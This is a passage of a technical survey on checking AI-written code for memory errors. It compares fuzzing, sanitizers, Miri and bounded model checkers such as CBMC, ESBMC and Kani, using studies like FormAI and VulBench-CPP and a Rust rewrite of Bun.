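Sanitizers and Miri need inputs, which a fuzzer can generate automatically. In the usual method, described in *PartiSan* (2017), the fuzzer runs the program on random inputs and keeps those that reach new code. It then changes these inputs, for example by flipping or deleting bytes, and runs the program on the results.

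For `find`, a harness would turn the fuzzer's bytes into an array and a value for `x`. The fuzzer would trigger the past-the-end fault almost at once, but it would almost certainly never trigger the overflow, because fuzzers mostly try inputs of a few kilobytes, which are far too small.

A fuzzer on its own detects crashes but misses an invalid read that doesn't crash the program. People therefore usually compile the program with a sanitizer, which turns such a read into a crash, as *Hyperfuzzing* (2023) explains. The sanitizer also slows each run, which matters because most runs find nothing new and fuzzing depends on making a great many of them. *Efficient Greybox Fuzzing to Detect Memory Errors* (Ba and Duck, 2022) reports a slowdown of 2.36 times with AddressSanitizer, much of it from starting and ending the program for each input. The paper's lighter sanitizer reduces the slowdown to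 between 1.14 and 1.27 times. The fuzzer AFL++ now includes SAND, which instead runs the sanitizers on only some of the inputs, according to *Hunting CUDA Bugs at Scale with cuFuzz* (2026).

### Reports and silence

A fault reported at run time is nearly always real, because the bad operation happened on that input. Serebryany and colleagues state that AddressSanitizer has no false positives. Early versions produced some, for instance when the compiler merged reads of two fields into one wider read that crossed the end of the object, but the developers fixed the cases they found. LLVM's developers likewise expect no false positives from UBSan. However, if the harness passes an input that the function was never meant to receive, such as a wrong array length, the mistake is in the harness.

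A run that reports no errors is much weaker evidence of safety than a reported error is of a bug. *Yuga* (2023) tested Miri on 27 artificial Rust bugs, each a wrong annotation about how long a reference stays valid. Miri reported a memory error in all 27 cases when it ran code that exploited the bugs, but in none of them without that code.

A completed formal proof covers every input that the harness allows, as long as the tool's assumptions hold. A failed proof is harder to interpret, because it may be a false alarm like Eva's about `a[mid]`. Jung and colleagues note that Kani, too, rejects some legal uses of raw pointers in Rust. Sanitizers and model checkers can therefore disagree about the same program, and they have done so on AI-written code.

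Kani's *From Fuzzing to Proof* (2022) compares fuzzing with formal proof on a small function that should return the nth element from the end of an array but is off by one. The harness uses Bolero, a Rust testing library, so it can run with either a fuzzer or Kani. Both found the fault, and the fuzzer's failing input was an array of five zeros with index 0. After the fix, the fuzzer ran more than a million inputs without a failure, but an untested input might still have failed. Kani proved in 0.9 seconds that none would. The harness only used arrays of length five, so the proof doesn't cover longer arrays.

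Kani's developers still recommend fuzzing code after proving it. A proof assumes the hardware and operating system behave as expected, whereas a fuzzer runs the real program on them.

### Two faults in s2n-quic

Delmas and colleagues report a more striking comparison from s2n-quic, Amazon's implementation of the network protocol QUIC. Its function `try_fit` calculates how much data fits into the space left in a packet. The packet must also contain the data's length, which QUIC writes in one byte if it is small and two if it is larger. Near the point where the length needs a second byte, adding a little data also lengthens this field, so the calculation is easy to get wrong.

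A fuzzer ran the `try_fit` harness 16,777,216 times in a little over ten minutes and found no failure, while Kani found a failing assertion in 20 seconds. Few inputs lie near the boundary, and Delmas and colleagues explain that code coverage doesn't guide the fuzzer toward them. An input closer to the boundary may not reach any new code, so the fuzzer has no basis for keeping it. Kani's solver searches directly for values that break the assertion, however rare they are.

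The other fault was an overflow in `decode_packet_number`. Kani found it in 2.8 seconds and the fuzzer in under a minute.

The `try_fit` result is weaker evidence for generic checks than it first appears. The harness compared the function's answers with those of a reference model, a second implementation that somebody had to write, so the failing assertion is part of a functional specification. A grader that checked only for panics and bad memory accesses might have missed the bug, whichever tool it used. For overflow, which is a generic property, the fuzzer also succeeded but took longer.

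Firecracker, Amazon's virtual machine monitor, provides a better example. Kani found that a guest system could make Firecracker panic at boot by placing a data queue at an address reserved for devices. Tests and fuzzing had both missed this bug, even though recognising a panic requires no reference model. However, Delmas and colleagues don't report how long that code had been fuzzed.

They also summarise their results as eleven bugs that "testing and fuzzing missed", but their table lists only three as missed by fuzzing. For the other eight it mentions only tests, which in one case included random comparison with a reference model. They developed Kani and chose the projects themselves, so these cases show that model checking can find bugs that fuzzing misses, but not how often it does.

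### What a grader gets at each price

The Kani project's 2022 announcement lists the tools in order of increasing effort: ordinary tests, Miri and sanitizers, fuzzing, Kani, and full provers. The same order suits a grader with a limited budget.

Running existing tests with sanitizers takes the least effort and compute. The grader recompiles the program, and the tests take roughly two to three times as long. Sanitizers catch faults that the tests trigger but do not detect, such as the bad read in the past-the-end `find`. For Rust, Miri can run the same tests. At the slowdown that Jung and colleagues measured, tests that normally take 10 milliseconds would take 30 to 70 seconds, so using Miri is mainly worthwhile for `unsafe` code.

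Fuzzing adds inputs that the test authors didn't think of. It needs a harness that produces permitted arguments, and the grader has to decide how long to run the fuzzer. One minute would have been enough to find the packet-number fault. Fuzzing a million generated programs for ten minutes each would take about 19 years of processor time. The inputs are partly random, so a program may pass one run and fail the next unless the grader fixes the random seed.

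Bounded proof can reuse the fuzzing harness through Bolero, so it needs little extra code, but its running time is hard to predict. Delmas and colleagues report that s2n-quic's 102 harnesses take 23 minutes, or about 14 seconds each, and Firecracker's 34 take 21 minutes, or about 37 seconds each. Engineers who know the code well maintain those harnesses, whereas Hifitime's automatically generated harnesses often timed out. A proof that finishes covers every input within the harness's limits, including rare ones like those that broke `try_fit`. Running the faster checks first lets a grader skip the proof for programs that fail them, and gives it some evidence if the proof times out.

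## What have these checks found in AI-written code?

The first large studies of AI-written code used only bounded model checking. Later work added sanitizers, tests and a comparison with human code, which changed the findings considerably.

### FormAI and FormAI-v2

In *The FormAI Dataset* (2023), Tihanyi, Ferrag and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write 112,000 C programs and checked them with ESBMC. Each prompt combined one of 200 topics, such as a QR code reader, with one of 100 styles, such as "excited" or "mathematical". The dataset includes only programs that compile, and they average 79 lines.

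ESBMC unrolled each loop once and had 30 seconds per program. It examined 106,139 programs and found a fault in 57,389, which is 51.24% of the whole dataset. Of the 197,800 faults, 45% were calls to the input function `scanf` that could write past the end of a buffer. Arithmetic overflow was also common. In one example, GPT-3.5 wrote a program that adds two numbers from the user, and the sum overflows for 2147483647 and 1. When asked for a secure version, the model added a check that the input is a number but left the overflow in place.

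*How secure is AI-generated Code* (Tihanyi, Bisztray and colleagues, 2024) extended the dataset to 331,000 programs from nine models, including GPT-4o-mini, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Falcon-180B. Removing near-duplicates left 310,531. This time ESBMC had 500 seconds per program and no fixed loop limit. It found faults in 62.07% of the programs, verified 8.27%, and was inconclusive on the rest. Some of the undecided programs may also be faulty, so the paper reports the figure as "at least 62.07%".

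The share of faulty programs ranged from 51% for Llama2-13B to 67% for Gemma-7B. GPT-4o-mini had the fewest faults per line, but ESBMC verified only 4% of its programs and left more of them undecided than any other model's. Tihanyi and colleagues conclude that no model was clearly the best.

The 8.27% figure is unreliable. When Tihanyi and colleagues tried the same settings on 1,000 randomly chosen programs, ESBMC verified 41.6% of them, a difference far too large to be chance. The share of faulty programs is more consistent, at 52% in the sample and 62% in the full dataset.

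Neither study included human solutions to the same tasks, so neither can show whether 51% or 62% is high. A person who writes a short example program may also leave `scanf` unprotected. FormAI-v2 compares AI-written code with human code only on how often C keywords such as `if` and `struct` occur.

The studies also didn't test whether the programs worked, so the stub version of `find` would have passed their checks with no errors. FormAI wasn't meant to measure correctness, and it would be hard to write tests for a prompt like "Create a board game … in an artistic style".

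### VulBench-CPP

*The Illusion of Safety* (Mahmud, Sikder and colleagues, 2026) added both human solutions and tests. Its benchmark, VulBench-CPP, contains 8,918 C++ programs for 851 programming-contest tasks. Three open-weight models, which anyone can download, wrote 7,223 of them: Gemma 3 27B, LLaMA 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B. Each model made three attempts at every task. The prompt asked for a complete, efficient program and did not mention security.

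The other 1,695 programs are human solutions that the contest site accepted, with at most two per task. They come from CodeContests, a dataset from 2021, before AI coding assistants were widely available. The models may have seen these tasks and solutions in training.

Mahmud and colleagues applied four kinds of check:

- **Tests:** they compiled each program and ran it on the task's public tests, where there were any.
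- **Static analysis:** cppcheck and clang-tidy search the source for suspicious patterns.
- **Sanitizers:** AddressSanitizer and UBSan monitored the program on the same test inputs.
- **Bounded model checking:** ESBMC unrolled loops ten times and had 60 seconds per program.

| Result | AI | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Program compiles | 91% | 98% |
| Passes every test, if it ran any | 19% | 75% |
| cppcheck warns | 38% | 45% |
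| clang-tidy warns | 30% | 59% |
| Sanitizer reports an error, of programs that compile | 9.3% | 2.6% |
| Sanitizer reports an error, of programs that ran a test | 15.5% | 4.3% |
| ESBMC reports a fault, of programs it could decide | 56.9% | 60.1% |

The contest site had accepted every human solution, yet only 75% passed all the public tests. So the test procedure probably rejects some correct programs, for example when a task allows several answers.

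The headline sanitizer rates of 9.3% and 2.6% understate how often these programs go wrong. Programs for 291 of the tasks count towards the total even though those tasks have no public tests, so a sanitizer could not detect errors in them. Excluding these programs gives rates of 15.5% and 4.3%.

Most of the difference comes from two kinds of fault. Sanitizers found signed overflow or an invalid shift in 5.05% of the AI programs that compiled and 0.66% of the human ones. They found heap buffer overflows in 2.39% and 0.24%, respectively. Out-of-bounds reads were less common in AI code (0.78%) than in human code (1.20%).

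### What the odds ratio of 2.15 measures

Mahmud and colleagues summarise each comparison as an odds ratio. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, p/(1 − p). The odds ratio here is the odds of a fault in an AI program divided by the odds in a human program, so 1 means no difference. For the programs that ran a test, the raw counts give:

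```
AI:     614 flagged, 3,353 not    odds = 0.183
Human:   43 flagged,   952 not    odds = 0.045
odds ratio = 0.183 / 0.045 = about 4.1
```

This is a little higher than the ratio of the two rates, 15.5/4.3 = 3.6. The two measures are close when an event is rare and differ more as it becomes common.

The raw ratio could mislead, because AI programs fail far more tests, and because nine attempts at one hard task are not nine independent pieces of evidence. Mahmud and colleagues therefore fitted a logistic regression, roughly

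ln(p/(1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁ · AI + b₂ · pass rate

where AI is 1 for an AI program and 0 for a human one. The adjusted odds ratio is e^b₁, which compares AI and human programs with the same pass rate. The method also allows for programs that share a task to resemble each other. The result was 2.15, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.52 to 3.03. The paper's abstract says that this also controls for code length, but the final model for sanitizers contains only the pass rate. Length was a candidate that the selection procedure dropped.

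Whether the statistical model should include the pass rate is debatable. An overflow or a bad write can make a program fail its tests, so comparing programs with equal pass rates removes part of the difference the study is meant to measure. Without the adjustment, however, the comparison is unfair to the AI models, because their programs are first attempts, whereas the human programs had survived the contest's judging. Neither 4.1 nor 2.15 measures how much more often a model makes these mistakes than a person does on a first attempt.

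The gap is at least stable. Mahmud and colleagues repeated the regression 200 times, each time with two randomly chosen AI programs per task to match the number of human programs. The median odds ratio was 2.55. Each model's sanitizer rate varied by at most 1.8 percentage points across its three sets of attempts.

Examples of good code in the prompt didn't clearly help. When Mahmud and colleagues added two clean human solutions to the prompt for each of 100 tasks, the sanitizer rate fell from 16.8% to 12.9%, which could be chance. The trial was too small to detect a reduction of less than about half.

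### The ranking depends on the tool

Among programs of equal length, AI-written ones have lower odds of a cppcheck warning than human-written ones (odds ratio 0.68, interval 0.57 to 0.81). An increase of one standard deviation in length multiplies the odds of a warning by about six. Most of the warnings concern code quality, such as a value that the program never uses, and reveal little about memory safety. Clang-tidy warned about human code almost twice as often as about AI code, and Mahmud and colleagues could not explain the difference.

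ESBMC's results also favour the models, with an odds ratio of 0.75 (0.61 to 0.92), but Mahmud and colleagues treat this as descriptive only. Because of timeouts and parse failures, ESBMC decided 59% of the human programs but only 33% to 39% of the programs from each model, so the compared sets were selected differently. Many of its counterexamples also use inputs that the contest task rules out. The models also differ from one another, and ESBMC found faults in a higher share of the Qwen programs it could decide (65%) than of the human ones.

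ESBMC flagged 56.9% of the AI-written programs it could decide in VulBench-CPP, which is similar to the rates in FormAI and FormAI-v2, although the settings differ. It flagged human-written code at least as often. As Mahmud and colleagues point out, a high ESBMC rate is therefore weak evidence of risks specific to AI.

### How far sanitizers and ESBMC agree

Two tools could rank the groups differently and still agree on many individual programs. To check this, Mahmud and colleagues used the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of programs that both tools flag divided by the number that at least one flags:

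J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The Jaccard index is 1 if two tools flag exactly the same programs and 0 if they flag none in common. Of the 4,962 programs that ran a test, sanitizers flagged 657, ESBMC flagged 1,280, and both flagged 120. The index is therefore 120/(657 + 1,280 − 120), or about 0.07.

ESBMC flagged about twice as many programs as the sanitizers did, so J could not have exceeded 0.51 even if ESBMC had flagged every program they did. Missing verdicts lowered J further, since ESBMC had no verdict for 438 of the 537 programs that only the sanitizers flagged. It passed the other 99, including one whose counter overflows only after about two billion loop iterations.

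Leaving out the programs that ESBMC could not decide raises J only to 0.09. The counts for the remaining 2,162 programs show how little the two verdicts have to do with each other:

| | ESBMC reports a fault | ESBMC passes the program | Share with an ESBMC fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanitizer reports an error | 120 | 99 | 55% |
| Sanitizer reports nothing | 1,160 | 783 | 60% |

A program in which a sanitizer found a real error was slightly less likely to fail ESBMC than one in which it found nothing, although both tools look for overflows and invalid memory accesses. The sanitizers can find only errors triggered by the test inputs, whereas ESBMC checks all possible inputs but only the first ten iterations of each loop.

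How a grader combines the tools matters as much as which tools it uses. It would reject 37% of the 4,962 programs if a flag from either tool were enough, but only 2% if both tools had to flag a program.

### Programs that pass their tests

The sanitizer comparison reverses among programs that passed every test they ran. Sanitizers flagged 14 of the 764 AI programs in this group (1.8%) and 27 of the 748 human programs (3.6%).

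Selection may explain this reversal. Only 19% of the AI programs passed all their tests, against 75% of the human ones, so the AI programs that passed probably include a larger share of easy tasks, with small numbers and simple arrays, where there is less to get wrong. The reversal also rests on just 41 flagged programs. Still, it is a reason to doubt that the odds ratio of 2.15 holds at every pass rate. The regression estimates a single ratio for all pass rates, so it can't show a gap that shrinks or reverses as programs pass more tests.

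Of the 614 AI programs that a sanitizer flagged, 600 also failed at least one test. A grader that already rejected programs for wrong answers would therefore have rejected only 14 more by adding sanitizers. Sanitizers would be more useful to a grader that has inputs but no expected outputs. More demanding tests could change these numbers.

### A frontier model's Rust code

Mahmud and colleagues make no claim about frontier or proprietary models, and the three models they studied are well behind the best of 2026. One large project, Bun, provides detailed evidence about a frontier model. Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside the browser. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, used a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to translate 535,496 lines of its code from Zig into Rust. Up to 64 copies of the model worked at once, and the translation took 11 days.

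Most of the evidence comes from *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026). Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he is not a neutral source. The project is not comparable to VulBench-CPP's first attempts, because the model was translating existing code, other copies of it reviewed every change, and the translation had to pass a test suite with over a million assertions before Sumner merged it.

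The rewrite was meant to improve memory safety. Zig programmers must release memory themselves, and Bun kept having leaks, uses of freed memory and double releases. The team already ran its tests with AddressSanitizer on every change and fuzzed the program continuously. In safe Rust, the compiler rejects uses of freed memory and double releases.

However, much of the new code interacts with C and C++ libraries, where the compiler can't give that guarantee. Sumner counts about 13,000 uses of the keyword `unsafe`, covering roughly 27,000 of 780,000 lines. An `unsafe` block is not in itself a fault, and most of these are a single line, such as one call into a C library.

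Bun's *Rust codebase audit* (2026), labelled "AI generated", counted 13,365 such blocks on 21 May. It estimated that about 9,300 could become safe code and about 4,000 would have to stay. Sumner's count in July was almost the same, so most of the conversion had not yet been done.

More seriously, the audit also reports that some of the functions marked safe "are wrong today". Rust programmers rely on the rule that safe code can't cause undefined behaviour, whatever arguments it passes. A function that breaks this rule can cause a memory error in a program whose own code contains no `unsafe`. In May, the Hacker News discussion *Bun Rust rewrite* linked to a report with the same complaint in its title, along with the claim that the code failed basic Miri checks. By July, according to Sumner, the team was running Miri automatically on a growing part of the code.

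One fault that the reviewing copies caught shows how a memory error can get past the Rust compiler. The new code called libuv, a C library, to close a pipe. Libuv does this later and keeps a pointer to the pipe in the meantime, but Rust released the pipe's memory as soon as the surrounding block ended. Libuv would then have used freed memory and released it a second time. The code still compiled, because the compiler can't check what libuv does with the pointer.

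After the merge, the team found more problems by fuzzing every parser in Bun, and 100 billion runs led to about 15 proposed fixes. The team also fixed memory leaks. In a test that bundled the same project 2,000 times, memory use fell from 6,745 MB in the last Zig version to 609 MB. Sumner credits Rust's automatic clean-up for several such fixes, but better leak detection tools also contributed.

Users already depend on the new code. On 19 July, Willison (2026) ran a command that showed the Rust version of Bun inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Bun had then released that version only as a preview.

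Sumner lists 19 known faults that the rewrite introduced and says the team has fixed them all. Some changed Bun's behaviour without crashing it. In one, the model put a necessary function call inside `debug_assert!`, which Rust removes from release builds, so automatic reloading of web pages stopped working in some projects. Debug builds worked correctly, so a grader that checked only those would have missed the fault.

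At least two of the regressions were panics. One came from a Rust function that reads text in 16-bit units and panics on an odd number of bytes, whereas the Zig code it replaced had ignored the stray last byte. The other came from an off-by-one index that was already in the Zig code. Real projects now reached that index because the translation had made a table of file names much too small. Rust stopped the program there, while the Zig version, which ran without bounds checks on macOS and Linux, would have written past the end of the array on those systems.

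## What does "verified up to a bound" guarantee?

ESBMC unrolled each loop once in FormAI and ten times in VulBench-CPP. The bound matters little when ESBMC finds a fault, because the failing execution lies within it. If ESBMC finds no fault, the meaning of "success" depends on how it treated executions that needed more iterations than the bound allowed.

### The end of the unrolled loop

With room for three rounds, a model checker turns `while (cond) body` into this:

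```c
if (cond) {
    body
    if (cond) {
        body
        if (cond) {
            body
            /* cond may still be true here */
        }
    }
}
```

The unwinding assertion is `assert(!cond)` at the marked place. If it passes, no execution that the harness allows needs a fourth iteration, so the unrolled program behaves exactly like the original and the result is complete for that harness. A passing assertion also shows that the loop always ends, and *Understanding Loop Unwinding* in CBMC's CProver manual describes this as a bound on the worst-case running time.

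The tool can instead put `assume(!cond)` there, which discards every execution that would continue looping. According to lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh, this version can show that a program is faulty but cannot prove it correct. Success then means only that no fault occurs within the bound.

Code after the loop may also go unchecked. Slides from KAIST, a South Korean university, give this example:

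```c
for (i = 0; i < 3; i++) sum += i;
assert(0);
```

The last line fails on every run. Without unwinding assertions, CBMC misses the failure at a bound of 3 and reports it at 4. CBMC counts how often the program checks the loop condition, and a three-round loop needs a fourth check to exit, so the bound must be one more than the number of rounds. CBMC's companion tool `goto-instrument` counts the rounds themselves, according to CBMC's *What is loop unwinding?*, so the same number can mean different things even within one toolset.

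With unwinding assertions on and a bound of 3, CBMC marks the unwinding assertion as failed but still lists `assert(0)` as "SUCCESS". A grader therefore can't trust the individual results when an unwinding assertion fails. Kani makes this clearer by marking checks "undetermined". In an example from Kani's *Loops, unwinding, and bounds*, a bound of 1 produces 66 undetermined checks and one failed check, the unwinding assertion.

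Both tools nevertheless end with an overall verdict of "FAILED". A grader that reads only that verdict would reject a correct program because the bound was too low. If only the unwinding assertions failed, the grader should record the result as inconclusive.

### Binary search at different bounds

For the correct `find`, the smallest sufficient bound is easy to calculate. Each round examines the middle candidate and keeps at most half of the others, so n candidates become at most ⌊n/2⌋. The number of rounds is therefore at most

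⌊log₂ n⌋ + 1

For 1,000 elements, the number of candidates shrinks from 1,000 to 500, 250, 125, 62, 31, 15, 7, 3 and 1, so a search can take ten rounds. A bound of 11 allows ten complete rounds, which covers every search in arrays of up to 1,023 elements. A bound of 5 allows four, which covers every search only in arrays of up to 15 elements.

Across all possible binary searches of a 1,000-element array, the first four rounds can examine only 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 different positions. With a bound of 5 and unwinding assertions off, the tool discards every search that doesn't find `x` at one of those 15 positions, including every search for an absent value.

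The table shows what CBMC's rules imply for three versions of `find` when the harness allows any array contents and any `x`. The past-the-end version starts with `hi = n`, and the looping version sets `lo = mid`.

| Array lengths | Bound | Unwinding assertions | Correct | Past-the-end | Looping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| exactly 1,000 | 5 | off | success | success | success |
| exactly 1,000 | 5 | on | inconclusive | inconclusive | inconclusive |
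| 1 to 1,000 | 5 | off | success | bad read found | success |
| 1 to 1,000 | 11 | on | success | bad read found | inconclusive |

On an array of exactly 1,000 elements, the past-the-end version doesn't read `a[1000]` until its tenth round, so a check bounded at 5 rounds misses the error. On a one-element array, it reads past the end in the second round. Including small arrays in the harness therefore exposes this fault even at a low bound.

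The looping version passes at every bound when unwinding assertions are off, because the tool discards the executions that never end. If the assertions are on, the looping version fails an unwinding assertion at every bound.

The overflowing version, with `(lo + hi) / 2`, would receive the same verdicts as the correct one, because only far longer arrays trigger the overflow. Even with 2³⁰ + 1 elements, it happens only in the last of 31 rounds.

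### Loops that are too long to unroll

A sufficient bound may be known and still be useless. Firecracker contains a function `gcd` that finds the greatest common divisor of two 64-bit numbers, x and y, by Euclid's algorithm. It sets `a` to x and `b` to y and runs this loop:

```rust
while b != 0 {
    let t = b;
    b = a % b;      // the remainder of a divided by b
    a = t;
}
```

When the loop ends, `a` is the answer. Neighbouring Fibonacci numbers take the most rounds, and 64-bit inputs need at most 93, so a bound of 94 is enough. Delmas and colleagues ran Kani with that bound on all pairs of positive 64-bit inputs, and Kani didn't finish within an hour. Its formula contains a copy of the 64-bit remainder calculation for every round.

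The harness also asserted that the result divides both inputs, which is part of a functional specification. Delmas and colleagues don't report how long the generic checks would have taken alone, so the example doesn't show that checking crash-freedom was the slow part.

VulBench-CPP contains a loop that can run for more iterations than any practical bound would cover. One of the Gemma programs repeatedly subtracts from `n` its smallest divisor above 1 and counts the steps in an `int`. If `n` is even, it subtracts 2 each time, so an even `n` of 2³² or more takes at least 2³¹ steps and the counter overflows. UBSan reported the overflow on three of the task's eight tests. ESBMC, run with a bound of 10 and `--no-unwinding-assertions`, returned success.

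This was one of 99 programs that a sanitizer flagged and ESBMC passed. Mahmud and colleagues trace only this one to the bound. Some of the others may have a different cause, such as division by zero, which UBSan reports but which they had set ESBMC not to check. ESBMC passed 1,501 programs, and because unwinding assertions were off, there is no way to tell which of those results are complete.

Switching off unwinding assertions is reasonable when the aim is to find faults. Contest programs often read a number and loop that many times, and ESBMC allows any value for that number, so an unwinding assertion would fail at any practical bound. However, a "success" reported with the assertions off is not a proof.

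Raising the bound didn't help either. With a bound of 20 and twice the time limit, ESBMC found faults in 832 programs, down from 1,103 in the original run on the same unedited code. It also decided 16.8% of the programs, down from 21.7%. Timeouts vary with the load on the machine, so the bound may not explain the whole drop.

ESBMC's *Verification Algorithms* describes "incremental BMC", a mode that raises the bound step by step, by default up to 50. At each step it first looks for a fault while ignoring longer executions, then checks whether it has fully unrolled every loop. It reports the program as correct only if the second check succeeds. This requires repeated solver runs, but a grader no longer has to guess a bound for each program.

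### Loop contracts

A loop contract avoids unrolling altogether. It consists of an invariant and, optionally, a decreasing quantity that proves the loop ends. Kani's *Loop Contracts* shows how the tool replaces a loop with code that contains none. Applied to `gcd`, with I for the invariant, the replacement is:

```
assert I
give a and b arbitrary values
assume I
if b != 0:
    run the body once
    assert I
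    stop
continue with the code after the loop
```

This lets a model checker apply the loop rule of deductive verification. The arbitrary values stand for the state before any iteration, however late.

For `gcd`, Delmas and colleagues describe the invariant that a > 0 and that any d divides both x and y exactly when it divides both a and b. It holds at the start, when a is x and b is y. Each round replaces b with the remainder a − q·b, where q is a whole number. Any number that divides a and b also divides this remainder, and any number that divides b and the remainder also divides a, so the common divisors stay the same. At the end b is 0, which every d divides, so a must divide both x and y. The decreasing quantity is b, since a remainder is always smaller than the divisor.

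With the contract, all 202 of Kani's checks passed in 0.54 seconds. The comparison with the hour-long run is not quite fair, because Delmas and colleagues had to weaken the claim about the result. The solver, Z3, did not automatically apply the statement about "any d" to the result, so they proved only that the result is greater than zero.

That weaker claim needs only the first part of the invariant. Each round sets `a` to the old `b`, which the loop condition guarantees is nonzero. The same condition rules out division by zero in `a % b`. A generic check of `gcd` therefore requires hardly any of this reasoning, and the difficult part of the invariant is needed only to prove that the answer is right.

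The difficult part also appears to contain an error. In the printed code, d runs only from 1 to a, and a round doesn't always preserve that narrower statement. For example, it holds when x = y = 10, a = 1 and b = 2, but after one round a is 2 and b is 1, and 2 divides x and y but not b. Kani should have rejected this invariant, so it is unclear why the check passed. The claim that the result is positive doesn't depend on the difficult part.

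A loop invariant removes the limit on loop iterations but not on inputs. The binary search in Kani's documentation takes an array of exactly five elements, so a proof covers only that length, even though Kani never unrolls the loop. The CBMC example in the CProver manual allocates an array of arbitrary size, so its proof covers all sizes.

An invariant alone also doesn't show that a loop ends. The version of `find` that loops forever keeps `lo` and `hi` inside the array, so it satisfies the invariant and passes every crash check. Requiring `hi − lo` to decrease on every iteration would expose the infinite loop, because some iterations leave that difference unchanged. Kani prints a warning when no decreasing quantity is specified.

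### What the annotations cost

Finding an invariant for each loop takes more work than choosing a number as a bound. But once Kani has proved a function's contract, it can use the contract in place of the function's code when checking its callers. In Firecracker, this cut the time to check a caller of `gcd` from hours to seconds. In Hifitime, checks on the callers of one central function had timed out after 90 seconds, but with the contract each took less than one second.

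The contracts and proofs for Hifitime, a library of about 9,500 lines, took 1,674 lines of harness code. Delmas and colleagues contrast this with Verus, a deductive verifier for Rust, whose published case studies needed about five lines of proof per line of code. The proofs differ in depth, so these ratios don't measure efficiency.

The AI coding assistant that worked on Hifitime proposed annotations, ran Kani, read the output and revised them, while a researcher chose the functions and reviewed the contracts. The result is encouraging for contracts but weak evidence that a model can find loop invariants. One table in the paper lists 83 guarantees about results, 30 requirements on inputs and one loop invariant, although another table mentions four loop invariants.

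Annotations also complicate grading, because an invariant that is too weak or too strong makes the proof of a correct program fail. A grader that requires the model to write invariants would test the model's proof writing as well as its code.

### k-induction

k-induction tries to get past the bound without a handwritten invariant. According to ESBMC's documentation, Sheeran and colleagues developed it for hardware in 2000, and Donaldson and colleagues refined it for C programs in 2011. ESBMC combines the two versions and runs three checks for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on:

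- **Base case, B(k):** no fault occurs within k rounds from the real starting state.
- **Forward condition, F(k):** no execution needs more than k rounds, which is what unwinding assertions check.
- **Inductive step, I(k):** if k − 1 rounds in a row pass their checks, starting from any state at all, the next round passes too.

If B(k) fails, the program has a fault. If both B(k) and either F(k) or I(k) hold, the program has none of the faults ESBMC was checking for. Otherwise, ESBMC tries a larger k until it runs out of time or memory.

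The inductive step can prove properties of loops that never end, which no bound can fully cover. K-induction therefore suits industrial controllers, which repeat one loop for as long as they have power. *ESBMC-Arduino* (2026), which applies the method to them, reports that a check for overflow within a single pass usually succeeds at a small k. But proofs about counters that keep their value between passes may end in "unknown".

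The inductive step often fails on correct programs, because "any state at all" includes states the program can never reach. For the correct `find` on 100 elements with k = 2, one such state is `lo` = −10 and `hi` = 19, which is unreachable because the program never makes `lo` negative. The midpoint is 4, a valid index, so the first round passes. If `a[4]` is larger than `x`, `hi` becomes 3 and the next midpoint is −4, so the second round fails its check.

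As in a deductive proof, the remedy is an invariant such as 0 ≤ lo and hi ≤ n − 1. Some tools look for invariants automatically. *Software Verification with CPAchecker 3.0* (2024), a guide to another C verifier, describes a generator that supplies invariants while k-induction runs, and reports that the combination works better than plain k-induction. ESBMC can infer ranges for integer variables or accept invariants from the user, but ESBMC's *Loop Invariants* warns that the tool doesn't yet handle user-supplied invariants correctly for nested loops, which are common in ordinary code.

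k-induction wouldn't find the overflowing counter in VulBench-CPP either. The base case would need about two billion rounds to reach the fault. The inductive step would fail, since it can start with the counter already at its maximum. ESBMC would therefore end with an inconclusive verdict, which is less useful than a counterexample but more accurate than "success".

### What a grade report must state

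A reader can interpret a bounded pass only if the report gives the unwinding bound, whether the unwinding assertions were on and passed, and the input sizes the harness allowed. For `find`, it would be enough to write "CBMC 6, arrays of 1 to 1,000 elements, any contents, bound 11, unwinding assertions on and passed." If the assertions were off, the entry should say "no fault found within the bound", and a grader shouldn't score it the same as a proof.

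For a proof by loop contract, the report should give the invariant instead of the bound and state whether the tool also proved that the loop terminates. For k-induction, it should give the final k and state whether the forward condition or the inductive step settled the result. Every report should also give the input sizes, because none of these methods extends a proof to arrays that the harness never creates.

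## When does a proof pass without checking anything?

The input sizes in a grade report come from the proof harness, which can also state other assumptions about the inputs. Those assumptions can affect the grade as much as the code does. Here is a harness for `find` in CBMC's notation:

```c
void harness(void) {
    int n = nondet_int(), x = nondet_int();
    __CPROVER_assume(n >= 0);
    int *a = malloc(n * sizeof(int));
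    __CPROVER_assume(a != NULL);
    find(a, n, x);
}
```

`nondet_int()` can return any `int`, and `__CPROVER_assume` discards every execution in which its condition is false. `malloc` reserves room for n integers with arbitrary contents. The harness therefore assumes that `a` points to n readable elements, which is fair. It allows every length up to 2³¹ − 1, the largest `int`. Searching an array of that length takes at most 31 rounds, so a bound of 32 covers every call, provided the solver finishes.

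This harness exposes the overflow in `(lo + hi) / 2`. The solver can choose n = 2³¹ − 1 and an `x` larger than every element. The first midpoint is then 2³⁰ − 1, so in the second round `lo` is 2³⁰ while `hi` is still 2³¹ − 2, and their sum doesn't fit in an `int`.

Suppose the author adds `__CPROVER_assume(n <= 1000)` before the call to `malloc` to speed up the run. A bound of 11 is then enough. But `lo + hi` can no longer exceed 1,998, so the overflowing version passes, including its unwinding assertions. The assumption is fair if the task limits arrays to 1,000 elements, but otherwise it hides the overflow.

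A slip in the same line can do more damage. An author who wants lengths from 1 to 1,000 might write `n < 1 && n > 1000`, which no number satisfies. The solver looks for values that meet the assumptions and break a check. With A for the assumptions, the formula from bounded model checking becomes

A ∧ SSA(Pₖ) ∧ ⋁ ¬φₚ

If A is always false, the whole formula is false whatever the program does, and CBMC reports success. This is a vacuous proof, one that succeeds because its assumptions exclude the executions it was meant to check. With a bound of 32 and unwinding assertions on, the verdicts would be:

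| Version | `a` has n readable elements | also n ≤ 1,000 | contradictory assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | success | success | success |
| Past-the-end | bad read found | bad read found | success |
| Overflowing | overflow found | success | success |
| Looping | inconclusive | inconclusive | success |

### Harnesses in real projects

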